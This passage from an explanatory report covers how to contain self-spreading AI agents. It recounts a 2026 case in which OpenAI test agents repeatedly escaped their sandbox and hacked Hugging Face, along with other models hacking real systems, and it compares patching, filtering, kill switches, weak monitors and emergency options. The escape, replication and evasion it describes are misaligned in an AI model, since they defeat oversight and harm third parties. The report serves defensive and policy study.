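AI executives called for more information soon after the disclosure (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report followed a month later.

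The most serious criticism concerns warnings from OpenAI's own staff. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, argued that OpenAI should replace its management.

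In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Marius Horatau blames the incident on ordinary mistakes. He points out that OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared service with network access. Browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break out of a sandbox, and he argues that OpenAI should have assumed the same. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) supports part of this argument, since expert assessments and test results had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

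Horatau is right that better isolation and a firmer response in June could have prevented the breach. But the agents' abilities also made ordinary incident response less effective. After OpenAI's staff found a break-in, closed the route and rebuilt the service, agents escaped again within hours of the tests restarting.

Other cases suggest that the problem extends beyond one test. The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, it said it had paused another unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the software-sharing site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

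Outsiders have had little chance to check how OpenAI handled the incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but their agreement excluded OpenAI's response and planned fixes from the review. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

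Regulators may have limited powers over a model that a company uses only internally. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Europe's rules might not cover the research model. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

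## Which technical measures would work against AI agents

Only a developer whose agents run on its own computers can use the measures that ended the July 2026 incident. Defenders' options against other agents depend largely on where the language model runs.

An in-house agent runs on computers its developer controls, as OpenAI's did. A hosted-model agent runs its software on other people's machines but sends prompts to a model that a company runs elsewhere, as PROMPTFLUX did with Google's Gemini. An open-weight agent carries its model with it or installs one on a machine it has taken over, like the laboratory worm that Guan's team built.

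Cutting off one model may not end an outbreak, because a single outbreak can involve more than one kind of model. In Palisade's tests, Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' computers but installed an open-weight model on the servers they broke into. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using any paid model accounts it might find on infected machines, but they warn that a future worm could use them.

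| Measure | In-house agent | Hosted-model agent | Open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Closes one way out, but agents may find others | Slows the spread | Slows the spread |
| Filtering | Very effective if the developer blocks all outgoing traffic by default | Networks can block access to the model | Can catch or slow transfers of the model |
| Seizing command channels | Cuts agents off from one another | The model company can refuse requests | There may be no central channel |
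| Kill switch | The developer stops the agents | The model company cancels the accounts | None, unless the worm contains one |
| Cleaning machines | Necessary even after the agents stop | Works if owners also change passwords | Other copies may retake the machine |
| Counter-agents | Unnecessary | Rarely worth the risk | Possible but unproven |

### Patching against many attacks

Patching protects a machine wherever the attacker's model runs, but it does less against a worm with several ways in. Suppose owners have closed each of ten flaws on 90% of machines. A worm that can use only one flaw finds 10% of machines open. A worm that can use any of the ten is shut out only where the owner has fixed them all:

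share of machines open = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

To bring the share of open machines back down to 10%, owners would have to close each flaw on about 99% of machines. Let R be the number of machines that each infected machine would infect if none had protection. An outbreak dies out if R is below 10 when 10% of machines are open, but R has to be below about 1.5 when 65% are open.

The calculation assumes that every machine could have all ten flaws, that each flaw is patched independently of the others, and that the worm can exploit each one reliably. Real machines run different software. If each flaw affects only a fifth of machines, the share open to attack falls to 18%, although it rises back to 64% for a worm that can use fifty such flaws. Owners who skip one patch also tend to skip others. In the extreme case, the same 10% of machines lack every patch, and the extra attacks don't let the worm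 infect any more machines.

Many weaknesses that a worm can exploit have no patch. A factory password, for example, can only be changed by the owner. Guan's worm had a 52% success rate against documented software flaws and a 55% success rate against mistakes in how people had set up or used a system. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use AI to search their own networks for such weaknesses, and that they automate patch testing. They expect a worm to be able to use a newly published flaw within hours.

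For in-house agents, the most important flaws are in the barriers that isolate the test environment. Fixing one of these flaws in early July did not keep OpenAI's agents contained.

### How much time a slow worm allows

Worms that query a language model for each target have so far spread much more slowly than Slammer. The next table shows how different doubling times would affect an outbreak the size of Slammer's.

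| Doubling time | Basis | From 1 machine to 75,000 | From 750 machines to 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | Slammer's early spread | 2.3 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 54 minutes | Palisade's chain of servers, if every copy succeeded | 15 hours | 6 hours |
| 30 hours | Average pace of Guan's worm until it held half the network | 20 days | 8 days |
| 3 days | An assumption, in line with Anthropic's forecast for household devices | 49 days | 20 days |

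Only the Slammer figure comes from a real outbreak. Guan's worm grew roughly linearly at first, so its average pace is a poor guide to how fast it would spread in a larger network.

Forty-nine days would give defenders much more time than they had in 1988 or 2003 to study captured copies, write patches and warn owners. If half of the remaining unpatched owners installed the patch every 30 days, about two-thirds of all owners would have installed it before the worm reached 75,000 machines.

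However, people can use that time only once they have noticed the worm. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion. A worm that doubled every three days would grow tenfold in those ten days.

The margin will probably shrink. Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and more efficient models to speed up such worms. If model calls are what limits a worm's speed, making them ten times faster would cut 49 days to about five. A better model would also waste fewer attempts. Witty's author started with a prepared set of victims, and an attacker who similarly started with 1,000 machines instead of one would save 30 days if the number of infected machines doubled every three days.

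Someone could also use AI to write a conventional worm, which would carry fixed attacks and spread at network speed without calling a model. Defenders would therefore have the extra time only against worms that work out their attacks as they spread.

### Blocking traffic

A developer can block all outgoing traffic from a test and then allow only the connections the test needs. This works even if nobody recognises the attack. Telling agents to stay within limits is not enough, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recounts that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left them connected. In three incidents, models broke into the systems of real organisations. One model published a malicious software package,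 and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

An agent loose on other people's networks may use any port, so blocking one port, as was done against Slammer, would achieve little. But an open-weight agent has to copy its model onto new machines. The model in most of Palisade's tests was about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it takes at least 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. At 10 megabits a second, the limit that Kristoff set on some of DePaul's traffic in 2003, it would take 26 hours.

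Air and colleagues list other signs that a copy is being set up, such as unusual GPU activity and new software for running models. They write that defenders might miss these signs because the agents in the study moved the files in several ways and set up each copy differently, and because companies that work with AI routinely transfer large models.

Transfers of smaller models are harder to spot. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter is about 4 gigabytes and would pass through Kristoff's limit in under an hour. The copies of Guan's worm that used a model on another machine didn't need to transfer one, although their prompts could still look unusual on a network where cameras and printers don't normally exchange text with a GPU server.

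Filtering is weakest against worms made of text. Matsuoka reports that even the most specific defence written into agents' prompts cut the OpenClaw worm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues urge developers to enable stronger restrictions by default, such as the sandbox that stopped the worm.

### Models, accounts and graphics processors

The company behind a hosted model can refuse an agent's requests, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. Refusing requests works much like seizing a command channel. It is harder to do against malware like ClosedQuorum, or against an agent using a stolen account that looks like a paying customer's. Guan and colleagues call even perfect controls by AI companies "structurally irrelevant" to stopping a worm that runs its own model.

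Agents may also be able to replace a channel that defenders close. In July, OpenAI's agents passed commands and data through text-sharing sites, file drops and datasets they had created on Hugging Face. Matsuoka notes that when one route failed, the agents found another. Conficker's defenders could calculate the worm's next 50,000 domain names in advance, but nobody can list in advance the channels that an improvising agent will use.

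Changing stolen passwords and keys is more dependable, because it works wherever the model runs and stops every copy that relies on them. Guan's worm shared each password it found with all its copies, so changing that password would have shut out every copy at once.

Responders could also target the machines with GPUs. Only five of the 33 machines in Guan's test network were meant to represent machines with a GPU. On a real network like that, disconnecting those five first would leave the worm's copies on the other 28 without a local model to send prompts to. Responders would have to find all five, because the worm redirects its prompts when one machine fails, and block access to models outside the network.

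Few servers exposed to the internet have GPUs suitable for running open-weight agents, but this will hinder the agents less as models shrink. An agent with money could also rent a GPU, for $1–2 an hour according to Air and colleagues, so cloud companies' checks on new customers and payments matter too.

Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine they were on, although nobody had suggested this. A download site could refuse requests from infected machines or warn their owners. This would not stop most copies, since agents usually transferred the files directly, but the site's records could help show where an outbreak had spread, as records from a sinkhole do.

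A more drastic proposal is to build the control into the chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. In principle, this could stop even an open-weight agent. But it would need protection against determined tampering and agreement among the countries that have such chips, and it would not affect the millions of GPUs already in use.

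### Commercial kill switches

Several companies now sell kill switches for AI agents. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, has customers route their agents' requests through a gateway, a server between the agents and their models. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, one set of rules flags risky behaviour for review and another blocks the flagged agent. MuleSoft says customers can pause one session, freeze one type of agent or halt all of them. The gateway enforces these stops, so the agent does not have to cooperate. The feature works only on gateways customers run themselves.

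CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, announced a similar product in November. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the product can cut off an agent's access to models through a gateway, but that the company is still developing controls for devices, cloud systems and user identities.

These gateway products suit a company whose own agents misbehave. They could also stop an intruder's agent that relies on a hosted model, if the network blocked every other route to that model. An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't need to go through the gateway.

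A person or program also has to decide when to use the switch. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Newer monitors may do better. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove delays like the one on 19 July. Automatic shutdown makes sense for a test, where a false alarm wastes a few hours of computing. A hospital that relied on its agents would need a much lower rate of false alarms.

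An open-weight worm stops by itself only if its author included a stop condition or made a mistake. Even then, a simple check inside the program, like WannaCry's, might not last if the worm can rewrite its own code. Guan's team added a check that let their worm start only inside the test network, and enforced it from outside the machines the worm could reach.

Defenders could try to create a stop condition by planting instructions to quit on decoy machines for the worm's model to read, much as text worms carry instructions for AI assistants. This might stop some worms, but it would be unreliable because a careful author would test the worm against such tricks first.

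### Dividing networks

Dividing a network into segments separated by firewalls limits how many machines each copy of an agent can reach, whichever flaw it uses and wherever its model runs. Guan and colleagues also recommend "zero trust" systems, which check identity and permission for every request, even from inside the network.

Matsuoka uses a small example to show why the connections between groups matter. Suppose each infected agent in one group infects a others in its own group and b in a second group. Each infected agent in the second group infects d others there and c in the first. Each round of infections is then larger than the last by a factor of:

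growth factor = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

In the example, a = 0.75 and d = 0.45, so the outbreak would die out in either group alone. But infections also pass between the groups, with b = 0.40 and c = 0.55, which raises the factor to 1.092, so the outbreak grows. Tighter isolation and faster removal cut all four numbers and lower the factor to 0.381.

With these invented values, segmentation alone would end the outbreak, because halving the traffic between the two groups, so that b = 0.20 and c = 0.275, gives a factor of 0.88. If a were above 1, segmentation could confine the worm to one group but not stop it from spreading there.

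Firewalls between segments also do little against a worm like NotPetya if they allow administrators' connections and one administrator's password works in every segment. Organisations therefore need separate credentials for each segment, as well as separate wiring or firewall rules.

### Cleaning and counter-agents

Restarting an AI agent does not remove a worm's instructions from the agent's startup files, add-ons or stored memories, and Matsuoka points out that replacing the model doesn't either. Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages in May 2026, was ordinary malware, but it added itself to the startup settings of AI coding agents, so it ran again whenever someone opened a new session.

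Owners therefore need to rebuild the agent's settings and memory from saved copies that it could not alter. Because surviving copies of the agent can attack a cleaned machine again, the safest order is to disconnect the machine, clean it, block the route the agent used to get in, change every password the machine held and then reconnect it. OpenAI's agents left a key behind, which shows that in-house agents need the same care.

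A counter-agent could look for infected machines and repair each one differently, which Welchia could not do. A slow worm would also give it time to catch up. Suppose a worm that doubles every three days has reached 750 machines when defenders release one copy of the counter-agent. If the counter-agent doubled every day, it would be on as many machines as the worm after about two weeks, at some 20,000 each.

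A counter-agent that spreads would have the same drawbacks as Welchia, and its actions would be harder to test beforehand. Owners could get most of the benefit by running repair agents on their own networks, with limited permissions and no ability to copy themselves. For machines whose owners do nothing, a court-approved operation from a central server would be easier to control than a counter-agent that spreads.

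### Rogue replication since 2024

Many of these questions go back to *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published at METR in November 2024. Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. In practice these would be open-weight agents, even if they began in-house, because they would have to take a copy of the model with them.

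AI companies have since given less weight in their safety policies to a model's ability to replicate on its own. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for any model with this ability. A revision in October 2024 made the ability a checkpoint that did not by itself trigger those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved replication into a research category in 2025, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

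Palisade's and Guan's results make those changes look premature, although they do not show that a model would replicate unprompted. But stricter policies at Anthropic and OpenAI could not have contained Guan's worm, because it ran on a model that anyone could download.

METR has shifted its attention towards AI companies themselves, and in 2026 it studied whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments", or unauthorised copies of themselves, inside those companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses the study. An AI system might do this because training rewards models for solving problems by any means available, and more computing power helps. An agent running inside the company would not need to smuggle out its weights or pay for GPUs. Its developer could still shut it down, but would first have to notice it among a great many legitimate agents.

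### RAND's options for a global emergency

If all of this failed, governments might consider much more destructive measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that a rogue AI was spreading around the world, could survive without human help, and posed an imminent threat to humanity and the US government. He considered only measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

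Exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless metal building weakens it tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly protected. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

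The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that using them may not be viable.

An internet shutdown could take three forms:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
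- **Shutting down the domain name system.** Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical approach. Stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, however, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Complete disconnection is impossible in practice, with more than 1,000 exchanges, about 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites.

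Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it without the internet, cut off from patches and advice as disconnected sites were in 1988. A shutdown would also do far more damage to hospitals, banks and power systems now than in 1988.

Vermeer's third option is specialised AI, in two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would seek out the rogue AI and delete it. The hunters would have an advantage because governments could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But restrictions that kept the hunters under human control might make them too weak to win. The rogue AI might also find and trigger any kill switch built into the vermin.

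Vermeer considers specialised AI the most likely of the three to work, though highly speculative. His scenario is extreme, and a worm like Guan's would not justify any of these measures. He deliberately left out more local steps, such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, which would cause far less harm. He argues that planning with partners before a crisis could allow rapid local and national responses.

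## Who would coordinate the response to a spreading AI agent

No organisation has the authority to direct a worldwide response to a spreading AI agent. Companies, response teams and police forces each control something the agent needs, and each acts under its own contracts and laws.

### Who would have to act

| Who | What they may do now | Role against Conficker | Commercial reason to hesitate |
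|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Stop agents on their own computers and close customers' accounts | New | Lost income, and lawsuits over what went wrong |
| Cloud companies | Suspend customers who break their terms, for example by attacking others | New | A false alarm cuts off a paying customer |
| Model download sites | Remove a model or refuse to send it | New | Most people who download it have legitimate uses |
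| Network operators | Filter traffic and isolate infected customers, within local law | Some warned infected customers | They bear the cost, while other networks get much of the benefit |
| National response teams | Warn and advise, and sometimes give orders to government agencies | Small | None |
| Police | Seize servers and clean machines, usually with a court's permission | Small | None |

Most of Conficker's defenders were security researchers, Microsoft, ICANN and the domain registries. Registries would matter less against an agent that improvises its channels.

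A developer has authority only over its own computers. If an agent has copied itself onto a stranger's server, the developer has no more right to break in and delete the copy than Welchia's author had. It would have to ask the owner or the police. Police can be slow, as they were with PlugX, although Germany's new law should let its officers act sooner.

Network operators have somewhat more freedom. EU rules on open internet access, for example, let a provider block traffic to protect the security of its network or its customers' devices. National response teams mostly rely on persuasion, as CERT did in 1988. CISA can give orders to US federal agencies but generally not to private companies.

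Developers want to stop their own escaped agents, but admitting to an escape can be expensive. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Lawsuits like this give companies a reason to prevent escapes, but they also discourage companies from disclosing the ones that happen.

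### RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how American officials and analysts handled an imaginary outbreak. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with different players. The 50 players acted as the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

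In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

The players wanted to know who was responsible before they chose a response, because the responses to different attackers conflicted. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and would have moved to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China and then discovered that an AI was responsible would have alienated a partner it needed.

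Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players would have strengthened the defences of essential services and military communications, isolated data centres that might be compromised, and prepared to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Worm defenders rarely needed to identify the attacker. Operators blocked Slammer's port without knowing who had written the worm. With an AI agent, responders need to find out whose model or account it is using, because that company may be able to turn it off. OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to work this out in July. But tracing a model is a narrower task than identifying a hostile government, and responders can start disconnecting machines before they finish either.

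The players also found that the government lacked much of what they wanted to use. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but did not know which machines those were or whether anyone could coordinate the shutdown. They wanted experts who could analyse an AI model quickly, and many noted that such people mostly work for private companies. They also wanted a response plan written in advance, backups for essential services and a private channel to the Chinese government. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the communications being used to organise the response.

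An exercise like this shows what measures people think they would need, not whether those measures would work. The scenario also began with agents that had already spread widely, which made drastic measures look more reasonable. But players in Europe also wanted advance agreement. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players who had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

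### Carnegie Mellon's response team

The closest equivalent of CERT for AI is AISIRT, a team at the same institute. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* announced it in November 2023. Its job is to analyse and respond to security incidents involving AI, and to lead research on how to handle them.

By July 2026, AISIRT was also helping review reports sent through FLARE-AI, an open-source platform for reporting flaws in AI systems. Anyone can fill in a form and send the report to developers, government agencies or download sites. AISIRT and CERT check the reports they receive and, where warranted, arrange for every affected company to learn of the flaw. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that people had often reported a flaw to only one company,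 even when dozens of products might share it.

This should help companies fix weaknesses before an agent exploits them, but it is slower than stopping an outbreak. AISIRT cannot order anyone to disconnect a machine. The US government's AI Action Plan also asks NIST, its standards agency, to help include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams generally.

### Duties to report

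Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from AI developers, examine their models, require them to reduce risks and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not disable copies that people had already downloaded.

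Companies must also report serious incidents involving their most advanced models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These come from a code of practice that most of the relevant companies have signed. The first report can be incomplete, provided the company records what it does not yet know.

SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

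An agent could spread widely before these deadlines. The table uses doubling times of 30 hours, the average for Guan's laboratory worm, and three days, the figure assumed earlier for household devices.

| Duty to report | Deadline | Growth if infections double every 30 hours | Growth if they double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 day | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
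| EU: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 times | 1.6 times |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 16 times | 3 times |
| EU: a person's death | 10 days | 256 times | 10 times |
| California: other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 4,096 times | 32 times |

A company can report sooner, but it may also conclude that it does not have to report at all. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required this but might not require it for future incidents. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must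 be before a company has to report it.

California's reporting threshold is higher still. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of the law's four types of incident did not apply. The remaining type covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's official analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent might not clearly meet this requirement when it has just begun to spread and is easiest to stop.

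Large developers must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are useful for oversight but far too slow to serve as an alert. After the July incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

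Enforcement has taken months. By mid-October, the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these cases.

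### The Paris Call

Governments and companies could also warn each other directly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, commits its signatories to sharing information and developing early warnings. It describes rapid alert systems as essential and suggests building on existing arrangements for cybersecurity. But it sets no deadline for alerts and names nobody to receive them. It says only that there is value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

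*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth. The agreement's firmest relevant promise is that developers will be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That would cover an incident like OpenAI's but not a worm that runs a downloaded model.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not the US or Chinese governments, Google, Meta, or the Chinese companies behind the open-weight models Qwen and GLM.

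### Volunteers or a standing body

Volunteers can organise quickly, as those fighting the Conficker worm did in about two weeks. A similar group for AI could recruit experts from competing companies without waiting for a government to hire them. It might also work more easily with people in countries whose governments distrust one another.

A response group that relies on trust is hard to expand. The Rendon Group warned that threats were growing faster than the number of vetted people able to fight them. It also recommended both a leadership team with formal decision-making and a consensus model without hierarchy, which could be hard to reconcile when a decision is due within an hour. AI adds a conflict of interest, because the people who know an escaped model best may work for the company that let it escape.

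A standing body with paid staff could answer calls at weekends, keep contact lists current, rehearse its plans and continue for years. With legal powers, it could also compel companies to act and protect those that act voluntarily from being sued for it. But an agency that can disconnect networks quickly can also do so by mistake or for political reasons, so its emergency orders would need strict limits and rapid review by a court.

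The two models can work together. A small permanent staff could run the alert system and call in volunteers to analyse the agent, while national authorities kept the power to give orders. This would address the Working Group's staff shortage without losing outside expertise, but it would not give anyone the power to issue orders worldwide.

### Ordering a worldwide block

Volunteers can ask anyone in the world to block an agent, but nobody has to comply. A standing body can give orders only where the law recognises its authority. The only order that could take effect worldwide within hours is a developer's order to stop a model that runs on the developer's own computers.

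Any other block would require many separate decisions. Microsoft counted 110 registries in the Conficker effort. If 110 organisations had to act, and each had an independent 99% chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%. If agreements made beforehand raised each organisation's chance to 99.9%, the chance that all of them would agree would rise to about 90%.

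In simulations, blocking by 40 well-connected ISPs was enough to contain a worm like Code Red, so a block does not always have to be complete. A few dozen large operators could agree to block an agent more easily than every network in the world could, but they would still need a reliable way to recognise its traffic.

### When a major country stays out

China joined the effort against Conficker, but a major country might refuse to join the next one. The formula for two connected groups shows what could happen then. Suppose that in each round, every infected machine in the participating countries infects 0.5 others there, and every infected machine in the country that stays out infects 2 others there. Each infected machine also infects 0.1 machines on the other side of the border.

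The growth factor is then 2.007, so the outbreak still doubles every round. The participating countries would have only about one infection for every 15 in the other country, but they could not end the outbreak on their own. They would have to keep removing new infections from abroad, or restrict traffic across the border, considerably disrupting everyone who uses it.

A treaty organisation would have no authority in a country that had not joined. Volunteers might still reach companies there, much as OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call without the US government, but those companies could do little if their government had forbidden cooperation. RAND's players wanted a channel to China set up before any crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat when they had to coordinate.
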